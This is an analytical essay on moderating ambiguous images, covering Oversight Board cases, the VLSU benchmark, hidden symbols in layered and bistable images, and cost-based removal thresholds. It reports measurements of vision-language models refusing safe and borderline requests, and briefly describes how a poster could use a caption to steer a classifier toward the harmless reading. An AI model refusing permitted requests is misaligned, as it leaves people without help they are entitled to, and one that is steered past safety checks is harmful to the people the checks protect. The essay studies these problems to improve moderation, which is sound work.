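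Meta's policy requires users to indicate their intent clearly, and the company removes content if the intent remains unclear. It therefore removes an ambiguous image posted with nothing to explain it, even if the symbol shown has common harmless uses.

Meta confirmed in its response, *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), that it allows posts that clearly condemn a banned organisation, discuss it neutrally or report on it. These exceptions do not include art. Meta acknowledges that a complete ban on these symbols could limit discussion of history, linguistics and art, but the seller of the rune prints benefited from a neutral caption rather than an exemption for artists.

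### The opposite default for emojis

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) looked at popular public posts containing the monkey emoji and found that most accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions about Black people, however, some users used it as a racist insult, some to comment on racism they had encountered, and some, apparently Black themselves, with humour.

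Both posts in the case were racist. A Brazilian user posted two film characters arguing over a monkey and labelled them as the football clubs Barcelona and Real Madrid. The post also had text about young Brazilian players, and its caption was a monkey emoji. In Ireland, a user commented on a video in which someone condemned the racist abuse of a Black woman. The user looked forward to "glorious fun" on the street with the monkeys. The comment is hard to understand without the video, which someone else had posted.

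Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible violations but took no action. The classifier judged the Brazilian post harmless and could not confidently identify the language of the Irish comment, which was English. Human reviewers also allowed both, and the first reviewer for the Brazilian post did not know Portuguese. Context was available each time, but the system did not give it in a usable form to whoever was deciding.

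Under Meta's rules, unclear emojis tend to stay up, whereas unclear symbols of banned organisations tend to be removed. Meta does not consider any emoji a violation in itself, but it may remove "ambiguous or implicit language" if extra context makes the violation reasonably clear. Its classifiers concentrate on explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. The difference could be reasonable, since a monkey emoji is much more often innocent than a Nazi symbol. But it means that a classifier can't apply a single policy on ambiguous content across a platform, because it first has to identify which kind of harm the second reading would involve.

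The rules in these cases concern implied meaning rather than shapes hidden in a scene, but they could still apply to a layered image once someone had found the shape. If the shape were a banned organisation's symbol, a caption such as "Winter morning" would not show the poster's intent towards it, so Meta's default would favour removal.

### What text adds to a picture

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, measured how well models combine an image with accompanying text. Its dataset has 8,187 pairs of a real photograph and a short message, covering 15 kinds of harm. Three expert annotators rated the image alone, the text alone and the pair.

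A photo of a rooftop and the remark "I've always wondered what falling feels like" are each harmless, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. Palaskar and colleagues write this pattern as S-S-U, for a safe image, safe text and an unsafe combination. The image, the text and the combination can each be safe, borderline or unsafe, which gives 27 possible patterns, but only 17 occurred consistently. In their dataset, clearly unsafe text always made the pair unsafe, but an unsafe image with harmless text could form a borderline pair, as with a disturbing historical photo and a question about its period.

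"Borderline" content here refers to a harmful subject without promoting harm, often to teach or inform. Palaskar and colleagues think models should handle such requests cautiously but still help. Being borderline is different from having two readings. A chemistry textbook is plainly a chemistry textbook whether the user asks about an experiment or a poison, but the user's apparent purpose changes.

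Each photo appears in the dataset only once, so the dataset doesn't directly test the same image with different messages. The effect of the text is the difference between the rating of an image alone and the rating of the image with its text. The table gives the percentage of cases that each of three models sorted correctly into the three classes.

| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Image and text together |
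|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.8 | 79.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2 | 80.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.8 | 75.2 | 60.8 |

GPT-4o scored 51%, not far above the roughly 40% a program would get by calling every pair borderline, the largest class. Models were around 90% accurate when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but 20% to 55% accurate on S-S-U pairs, in which the image and text are each safe but unsafe together. In about a third of all errors on pairs, the model had judged the image and the text correctly on their own but misjudged the combination.

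Newer models did somewhat better in a simpler test that counted borderline pairs as safe. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 scores among the models, at 74.6%, compared with 91% for people. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

Palaskar and colleagues also measured two models' refusal rates, in percent, under one instruction that stressed harmlessness and another that stressed helpfulness.

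| Model and instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmless | 34.7 | 62.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 1.5, helpful | 4.6 | 10.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, harmless | 12.9 | 23.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, helpful | 22.7 | 30.7 | 57.5 |

The instruction made Gemini more or less willing to answer all requests, without making it much better at telling borderline requests from unsafe ones. Stressing helpfulness made Qwen refuse more of the safe and borderline requests and fewer of the unsafe ones, which is worse on all three types of request. Wording alone is therefore an unreliable way to teach a model which requests are unsafe.

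These are requests to an assistant, whereas a moderation system usually judges a post with its caption. The weakness probably applies to both, because both must interpret an image and text together. Some image classifiers don't consider the accompanying text at all. Palaskar and colleagues describe LlavaGuard as pairing an image with a written policy but no user message. Developers could add an exemption for condemnation to such a policy, but the classifier can't apply it if the condemnation is in the caption.

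Captions also have limited value when the encoder has missed a hidden message. Palaskar and colleagues found that models' verdicts on image-text pairs agreed more closely with their verdicts on the text than with those on the image. If a model detects only the surface scene of a layered image and the caption is innocent, both parts look safe. A strange caption could still help, because some extremists hint at what they have hidden. A caption that doesn't fit the visible scene would be a simple signal to check blurred or shrunken copies of the image.

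### Faked and missing context

Relying on context is risky because the poster writes it. An extremist could copy the caption from the rune drawings almost word for word. The Board noted that this caption left out the Nazis' use of the rune, but still treated the caption as neutral. The problem is worse for models, which respond to suggestion as people do. In the duck-rabbit experiments by Takatsuki and colleagues, mentioning Easter made models more likely to report a rabbit. A poster could similarly use a caption to steer a classifier towards the harmless reading of a bistable image.

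Context that points to a harmful reading is stronger evidence than context that points to an innocent one, because few people have a reason to fake it. Someone who wants to spread hate may pretend to be a historian, but a historian has little to gain from adding "Defend Europe" and a rifle. A platform can therefore take a threatening caption close to face value, and require more than a neutral caption before it allows a symbol that is rarely innocent.

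An image can also lose its context when someone reposts it without the caption, and Meta's own process sometimes separates the two. According to The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram*, Meta removed a Brazilian post celebrating lesbian couples because it contained a slur that many lesbians have reclaimed. The Board found that reviewers had judged a single image from a set, and that the image they removed didn't contain the word.

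Ignoring context punishes people who have good reasons to show harmful material. NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* describes two videos of sexual harassment on buses, one from an Indian news organisation. Their captions drew attention to women's safety, but Meta removed both under a policy on sexual exploitation. Meta's Oversight Board wanted them to stay up with age limits and warning screens. So a platform can restrict who sees an image, or warn viewers about it, instead of removing it or leaving it alone.

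The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how automation can multiply this kind of mistake. A user had posted a parody of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. A reviewer wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and Meta's software then removed matching copies. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 times, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Libraries of hateful templates, like the one in Adaptive View Retrieval, carry a similar risk, because matching a hidden symbol can't distinguish a recruiter's post from a newspaper's report about that post.

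These cases don't show how common such errors are. The Board selects its cases, often because something went wrong, and people who appeal probably have stronger grounds than those who don't. No one seems to have measured how often posters invent innocent context, either.

The reply is less persuasive for layered images, because reporters and campaigners who want to expose a hidden message usually have to point it out. A caption that names and condemns the message is fairly good evidence of intent, but one that describes only the street or the snow gives no reason to excuse the hidden message. An artist may want viewers to discover a disturbing image unaided, and someone may share a layered image without noticing its message. In both cases, removal without a penalty would be fairer than a strike, especially if the user could add an explanation and repost. The Board has repeatedly recommended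 that Meta give users a chance to correct their posts.

The poster has less control over viewers' comments and reports than over the caption, although a coordinated group could fake them too. In the Knin case, comments and reports were the most direct evidence that the audience had understood the rats as Serbs. Because they arrive only after people have seen the image, a platform can use them to reopen a decision but not to screen an upload.

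## Which reading a safety classifier should act on

Captions, comments and local knowledge can help a platform work out what an image means to the people who see it. The platform must then decide whether to remove an image that only some of those people find harmful. There are five candidate rules:

- The likeliest-reading rule: act on the reading that most viewers reach.
- The worst-reading rule: remove the image if any plausible reading breaks the policy, however few viewers reach it.
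- The expected-harm rule: estimate the cost of leaving the image up and the cost of removing it, and choose the cheaper option.
- The audience rule: judge the image by how the people who will see this particular post will read it.
- The report-both rule: have the classifier list every reading it finds, and let a written policy or a person decide.

### A threshold on viewer share

Let s be the viewer share, the fraction of the audience that reaches the harmful reading (not to be confused with Shieldstral's score). Suppose that leaving the image up costs M for each viewer who sees the harmful reading, and that removing it costs F for each viewer who doesn't. For an audience of N people:

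cost of leaving it up = N · s · M

cost of removing it = N · (1 − s) · F

Removal is cheaper when sM is greater than (1 − s)F, which rearranges to

s > F / (F + M)

The likeliest-reading rule sets this threshold at 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The worst-reading rule sets it near 0, which treats M as far larger than F. The expected-harm rule allows any values of M and F. If M = 9F, for example, the threshold is 0.1.

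Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version of this result for classifiers, using the probability that a case belongs to a class instead of a share of viewers. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

Suppose 5% of viewers see the harmful reading of an image in a general feed, and 80% see it when the image appears beside a caption that hints at it. The table shows the costs for 1,000 viewers in each setting, with M = 9F.

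| | General feed (s = 0.05) | Beside the hint (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who see the harmful reading | 50 | 800 |
| Cost of leaving it up | 450F | 7,200F |
| Cost of removing it | 950F | 200F |
| Likeliest-reading rule | Leave | Remove |
| Worst-reading rule | Remove | Remove |
| Expected-harm rule, M = 9F | Leave | Remove |

The expected-harm rule would also remove the image from the general feed if M were more than 19F. With M = 9F, the right decision depends on the post as well as the pixels. If 900,000 people saw the image in the feed and 10,000 saw it beside the hint, the combined viewer share would be about 6%, and a platform that made one decision for all copies would leave them up.

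### The likeliest reading and majority labels

Acting on the most likely reading makes a classifier's decisions predictable. Someone who posts a picture that nearly everyone sees as a rabbit can expect it to stay up. This rule also produces the wrong decision for as few viewers as possible, because the decision always matches the majority's reading.

But a majority rule gives equal weight to showing a viewer hate speech and withholding a harmless picture from one. An image would stay up if 40% of viewers saw a hidden slur in it, and someone who designs messages for insiders could easily keep that share below half.

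A platform can end up with this rule without choosing it. Developers often train classifiers on labels that a majority of annotators agreed on. If 30% of viewers see the harmful reading of an image and three people label it, there is a 78% chance that at most one of them will see that reading, and the image will go into the training data as harmless. If 10% of viewers see it, the chance is 97%. Lowering the classifier's threshold later can't restore the lost information, because an image that one annotator in three found harmful has the same label as one that nobody did.

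Two projects kept the individual judgements instead. *Just a strange pic* (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity to rate 1,000 generated images together with their prompts. Each person rated about 50 images, so each image received roughly 32 ratings. With 32 raters, a reading that 10% of people see has a 97% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 27% for three raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) also compares ratings across demographic groups. It asked each rater how harmful they found an image and, separately, how harmful they thought other people would find it, both on a scale from 0 to 4.

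Neither project set out to measure ambiguity, and a harm rating doesn't record what the annotator saw. Two people may see the same symbol and disagree about whether it is offensive, or give the same low rating because one saw nothing and the other didn't find the symbol offensive. Estimating s would also require annotators to say what they saw. *Just a strange pic* invited free-text comments, which could have recorded this, and describes them as indispensable for understanding how people reasoned.

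### The worst reading and chance resemblance

The worst-reading rule is hard to evade, because adding a harmless reading to a harmful image doesn't protect the poster. It also doesn't require an estimate of s, which platforms rarely have. But it can wrongly flag images that resemble something harmful by accident.

In 2013, the American retailer JC Penney advertised a kettle on a billboard beside a motorway in Culver City, California. Customers complained online that it looked like Hitler, according to WILL's *Tempest Over A Teapot*. The company said any resemblance was unintended. The billboard came down, according to CBS News' *Teapot On JCPenney Billboard Resembles Hitler*. It is hard to argue that the kettle promoted Nazism, even to viewers who saw the likeness, so M was probably small. The worst-reading rule would still have blocked the advertisement.

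Software that searches many versions of each image would find far more accidents like this. Suppose that one transformed copy of an innocent image has a 1 in 10,000 chance of resembling any given hate message. With the seven views that Chen and Soydaner use and the 62 messages that Qu and colleagues collected, there are 434 comparisons per image. If they were independent, the chance of at least one match would be

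1 − 0.9999⁴³⁴ ≈ 4%

Adding ten rotations of every view would raise it to about 38%. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figures would be lower. Chen and Soydaner's system also doesn't remove an image just because one view matches. A filter that did would eventually remove many innocent pictures if its developers kept adding views.

Models may also report a shape that isn't there. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested this in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* with photographs of objects in which people see faces, such as electrical sockets. They asked models to choose a category for each of 400 face-like regions that people had read as something other than human, such as an animal or a cartoon. They then repeated the question with three controls from the same photographs: a piece of background, the face-like region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a flat patch of the region's average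 colour.

The table gives the percentage of each that three models called "human". In the rows marked "hint", the question added that the crop might contain a face-like pattern, and the human and animal categories included patterns that only resembled human or animal faces.

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
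| LLaVA-1.5-7B, hint | 96.2 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, hint | 80.5 | 86.0 | 98.8 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLM, hint | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Without the hint, LLaVA answered "human" much less often when the tiles of the face were shuffled, so its answer depended on their arrangement. Qwen2-VL's answer did not depend on the arrangement, and when Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 flat patches, it described a person in every one. With the hint, LLaVA labelled nearly everything human, including blank colour.

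The test used small, older models and showed them faces instead of hate symbols. However, a moderation prompt that warns of hidden patterns resembles the hint, and the result shows that such a warning can make a model's answer worthless as evidence.

People may have a milder version of the same problem. Pareidolia is seeing a face or another familiar form where there is none. *No common factor for illusory percepts* measured it by showing people the same pictures of pure noise in two tasks, with faces expected in one and letters in the other. According to the paper's full title, pareidolia is linked to a tendency towards delusions, so reviewers probably differ in how readily they see things that aren't there. A platform could check its reviewers by mixing blurred ordinary photographs into their queue.

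US advertising law has a similar rule, but it applies only to readings that meet a minimum of plausibility. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holds a seller liable when reasonable consumers could take an advertisement in several ways and one of those meanings is false. The seller isn't liable if only an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the audience misunderstands the advertisement. The FTC's example is people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

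The worst-reading rule needs a similar limit for images. A platform could require that people who don't know which shape to expect can find it in a normal view, such as a thumbnail. It could also shuffle the image's tiles, as Chen and colleagues did, and disregard the model's report of a shape if the model still reports it after the shuffle. A minimum viewer share would help too. Requiring s to be at least 1% is equivalent to the expected-harm rule with M = 99F, so the worst-reading rule with a minimum share is a strict setting of the expected-harm rule.

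The worst-reading rule has another drawback when a post combines several elements. Palaskar and colleagues found that models often misjudged safe and borderline image-text pairs if either part looked unsafe. The models treated a harmless question about a disturbing historical photograph much like harmful content.

### Expected harm and where the costs come from

The expected-harm rule requires a platform to state its priorities. It also allows different thresholds for different harms, so the platform can treat a possible call to violence more strictly than a possible rude joke. However, someone has to guess M and F, and the result looks more precise than those guesses.

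Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure the costs. They surveyed 160 social media users about the decisions of a fictional platform on 40 tweets. The users rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision, and half of them used an open-ended scale designed to preserve ratios between ratings. The researchers rescaled those answers to run from −100 to 100 and obtained these averages:

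| Decision | Rating |
|---|---|
| Hateful post correctly identified | 18.15 |
| Harmless post correctly left alone | 36.32 |
| Harmless post wrongly treated as hateful | −16.69 |
| Hateful post missed | −28.08 |
| Decision passed to a human moderator | −4.82 |

If only mistakes count, M is 28.08 and F is 16.69, so M is about 1.7 times F and the threshold is 37%. In Lammerts and colleagues' table, users rated missed hate speech as the worse mistake, although the paper's text says users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished.

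The threshold changes if correct decisions count as well. Getting a harmless post right instead of wrong is worth 36.32 + 16.69 = 53.01 points, and getting a hateful post right is worth 18.15 + 28.08 = 46.23. Elkan's general formula uses these differences:

53.01 / (53.01 + 46.23) ≈ 53%

The same survey therefore supports a threshold on either side of one half. Elkan recommends measuring all outcomes from the same baseline, and using the neutral rating of zero as that baseline favours the 53% figure. Lammerts and colleagues preferred to emphasise mistakes because of the harm hate speech does. The ratings measure approval of decisions about written posts, not harm, and they don't cover images that only some viewers understand.

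F also depends on what the platform does to the post. German constitutional law similarly distinguishes between punishing a statement and stopping its repetition. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 28 March 2017, 1 BvR 1384/16* (2017) concerned a publicist fined for stating that no Jew had been deported to Auschwitz "since 1944". The criminal courts had taken this as a denial that any deportations took place during 1944. The Constitutional Court considered it equally plausible that he meant the deportations ended that year. It set the conviction aside because the criminal courts had not given compelling reasons for rejecting the harmless reading.

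The standard is lower when a court only forbids someone to repeat a statement that violates another person's rights. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 25 October 2005* (2005), a harmless reading doesn't by itself prevent such a ban. The speaker can avoid the ban by clarifying what they meant. A platform could similarly set a low threshold for adding a warning screen or asking the poster to explain, and a much higher one for penalising the account.

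The formula's other weak point is its assumption that every viewer who misses a harmless picture bears the cost F. Most people lose almost nothing when one more street scene disappears from their feed. The main loser may be the poster, who bears the cost once, however large the audience. If that cost is C, removal is cheaper when

s > C / (N · M)

In this version, the threshold falls as the audience grows. Suppose removing an image harms its poster as much as 100 exposures to the harmful reading harm viewers. An image with s = 0.05 should stay up if it has 1,000 viewers, since 50 of them see the harmful reading, but it should come down if it has 10,000, since 500 do. A platform could therefore reasonably recheck ambiguous images as they become popular.

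### The audience that will actually see it

The audience rule concerns how to measure s, so it can be used with any threshold. The rule makes sense because images like those with hidden slogans do harm mainly through the people who understand them. The same picture can be nearly meaningless in a cooking group, while its meaning is obvious in a forum where members share such pictures every day. Similarly, when a seller aims an ad at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

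But a platform screens an upload before it has an audience, and the poster can later change who sees the image or how they read it by sharing it with insiders or adding a hint in the comments. A decision based on the first audience can be out of date within hours. A platform could reduce this problem by checking again when the caption changes, comments mention a hidden meaning, or the post starts to spread in a new group.

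A more basic objection is that the audience rule protects a message from removal as long as only a small share of viewers understand it. In an audience of ten million, 5% is half a million people. If the loss from removing an image grows in proportion to its audience, the size of that group is no reason to remove it, because the other 9.5 million people would lose something too. If they would lose almost nothing, the version of the formula that counts a single loss to the poster is the better guide.

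### Reporting both readings

A classifier preserves the most information when it lists what it finds in an image without deciding whether to allow the image. A museum, a children's game and a news site can then apply different policies to the same description, much as Song and colleagues applied many policies to one set of recorded facts. A person who disagrees with a decision can also see whether the mistake was in the description or the policy.

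Listing the readings still leaves the decision to a written policy or a human reviewer. The policy needs a threshold, and a reviewer without one will apply their own. People also can't review every image.

Research on when a machine should pass a decision to someone else is known as learning to reject, and *AI, Meet Human* (2024) traces it to Chow. The paper's moderation example is a model that learns to recognise sarcasm or humour and makes no decision on those posts. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) explains that abstaining makes sense because it is usually better than being wrong.

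The same costs show when to ask for review. Let p be the probability that an image is harmful and R the cost of a review that settles the matter correctly. Leaving the image up costs pM on average, and removing it costs (1 − p)F. Review is the cheapest option when

R / M < p < 1 − R / F

If only the negative ratings from the survey by Lammerts and colleagues are counted, with R = 4.82, the platform should review posts with a probability between 17% and 71%. If the positive ratings for correct machine decisions are also counted, review is never the best choice. That comparison undervalues review, because participants rated only the delay while a post waited for a moderator, not the value of the moderator's decision.

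Lammerts and colleagues also simulated the policy with three hate speech classifiers, counting only mistakes and the burden of review. On posts from the same source as the training data, the best policy sent 20% to 32% to people, and accuracy on the rest rose from about 85% to 92% or more. On posts from a different source, it sent at least 98% to people, so the classifiers were almost useless there. Layered images are similarly unfamiliar, but the result could be worse, because a model that misses the hidden message has no basis for sending the image to a person.

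### When nearly every image is harmless

The discussion so far has assumed that the image is known to have a harmful reading. In practice, a classifier has to detect that reading first, and if harmful images are rare, most of the images it flags may be false positives.

Let b be the share of images that are harmful. The share of flags that are correct is

(recall · b) / (recall · b + (1 − specificity) · (1 − b))

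Adaptive View Retrieval, Chen and Soydaner's method, has a recall of 95.9% and a specificity of 90.6%. The table shows what these rates would mean for a million images.

| Harmful images | Number | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 96 | 4 | 93,991 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,590 | 410 | 93,060 | 9% |
| 1 in 5 | 200,000 | 191,800 | 8,200 | 75,200 | 72% |

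If one image in 10,000 is harmful, a team spending ten seconds on each flagged image would need about 260 hours to find 96 harmful ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.99%.

These rates come from layered test images, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs could be much lower, or higher if folds and shadows confuse the system. Nobody has published that rate. The proportions of harmful images are only examples.

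A classifier's probabilities can be misleading for the same reason. Qu and colleagues trained on a set in which half of the images were hateful. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the proportion changes. In terms of odds, the probability of "harmful" divided by the probability of "harmless":

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

A score of 99% on a balanced set means odds of 99 to 1 that an image is harmful. If only one upload in 10,000 is harmful, the odds fall to about 0.0099, a probability of about 1%. This correction for the lower rate of harmful images assumes that only the proportions change, while harmful and harmless images each look as they did in training. That assumption fails if the harmless class had no ordinary photographs in training but includes them in deployment, so even the corrected probability needs checking on real uploads.

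Uncertainty about whether the message exists also changes the viewer-share rule. If q is the probability that a flag is correct, the expected viewer share is q · s, and removal is justified only if

q · s > F / (F + M)

If one image in 100 is harmful, q is about 0.093. That is below the threshold of 0.1 for M = 9F, so the platform shouldn't remove images on the flag alone, even if every viewer would notice a real message. If one image in 10,000 is harmful, M would have to be about 980 times F to justify removal on the flag alone.

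A second check is therefore more useful than a lower threshold. An independent check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 9% to about 51%, or from 0.1% to about 1%. A similar model would help less as a second check because it would repeat many of the first model's mistakes. A person shown the clearest view of the image and the suspected message could often confirm or reject the flag quickly. Chen and Soydaner also recommend human review.

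### Layered images contain both, bistable images force a choice

In a layered image such as the "OBEY" scene, the street and the word are both present, so a classifier doesn't have to choose between them. It should report any hidden word it detects with enough confidence, even if few viewers would notice the word. A platform that bans slurs in small print would have no good reason to allow a slur formed by the coats in a scene.

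Viewer share still affects what the platform does next, including how urgently it acts, but the current share is a poor guide to how many people will see the message later. Qu and colleagues' definition of a low-visibility image includes those that people recognise only with a hint, and anyone can supply a hint. Suppose an image has s = 0.05 today and a 10% chance that an explanatory comment will spread with it and raise s to 0.8. The expected viewer share is

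0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125

That is above the 0.1 threshold, although the current share is below it.

A complete slogan is unlikely to appear in a scene by accident, so finding one is good evidence that somebody put it there. A rough face or simple geometric symbol is weaker evidence because many ordinary arrangements resemble one. A platform should therefore require more confirmation for simple shapes than for whole words.

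Bistable images do require a choice. If the same lines can form a harmless animal or a hateful caricature, each viewer sees one at a time, and the poster may have noticed only the animal. The classifier should check for each reading separately and report both if the image supports them. The platform can then estimate what share of the audience will see the harmful one and compare it with its threshold. Before it penalises the poster, it should have a reason to reject the harmless reading, such as a caption that points to the caricature. The German court required such a reason for a conviction.

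For the photograph of unmarked capsules, the platform needs the probability that the capsules are drugs, as in Elkan's original rule, rather than the share of viewers who think they are. Viewers' guesses don't change what the capsules are, and a sale would be harmful even if every viewer took them for vitamins. Viewer share suits hate speech and threats, which do much of their harm through what they communicate.

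### Upload filters, report queues and input checks

The costs also depend on where the classifier is used.

| | Upload filter | Report queue | Model's input check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Every new image | Images that users have reported | Images that a user sends to an AI assistant |
| Share that is harmful | Very small | Much larger | Depends on the product |
| Cost of a miss | People see the image until someone reports it | People keep seeing it after a report | The assistant may help with something harmful |
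| Cost of a false alarm | A harmless post disappears or waits | A post already in circulation disappears | A reasonable question goes unanswered |
| Evidence of the intended reading | The caption, if any | Comments, reports and the actual audience | The user's question |

An upload filter has the least information and handles the largest number of harmless images, so automatic removal is rarely justified for an uncertain reading. The filter can mark the image for another check or keep it out of recommendations until there is more evidence. Automatic removal is easier to justify for a confirmed copy of a hidden slogan, because q is then close to 1.

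A report queue can use a lower threshold for review. If one in five reported images were harmful, about 72% of the flags in the earlier calculation would be correct. But some viewers have already seen the image by the time it is reported, and a review that takes several days is much less useful.

For an input check, the relevant harm usually comes from the assistant's answer. Whether stricter refusals are worthwhile depends heavily on how many requests are unsafe. In Palaskar and colleagues' refusal tests, stressing harmlessness instead of helpfulness made Gemini 1.5 refuse more requests of every kind, including safe ones. If requests arrived in the same proportions as in their dataset, where a third were unsafe, the stricter instruction would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were at least 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If one request in 100 were unsafe and the rest were safe,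 a harmful answer would have to be about 81 times as bad.

Unlike a filter, an assistant can also give an answer that is safe under both readings. If a user asks how to store the unmarked capsules, it can say that it can't identify them, suggest keeping them away from children, and recommend asking a pharmacist what they are.
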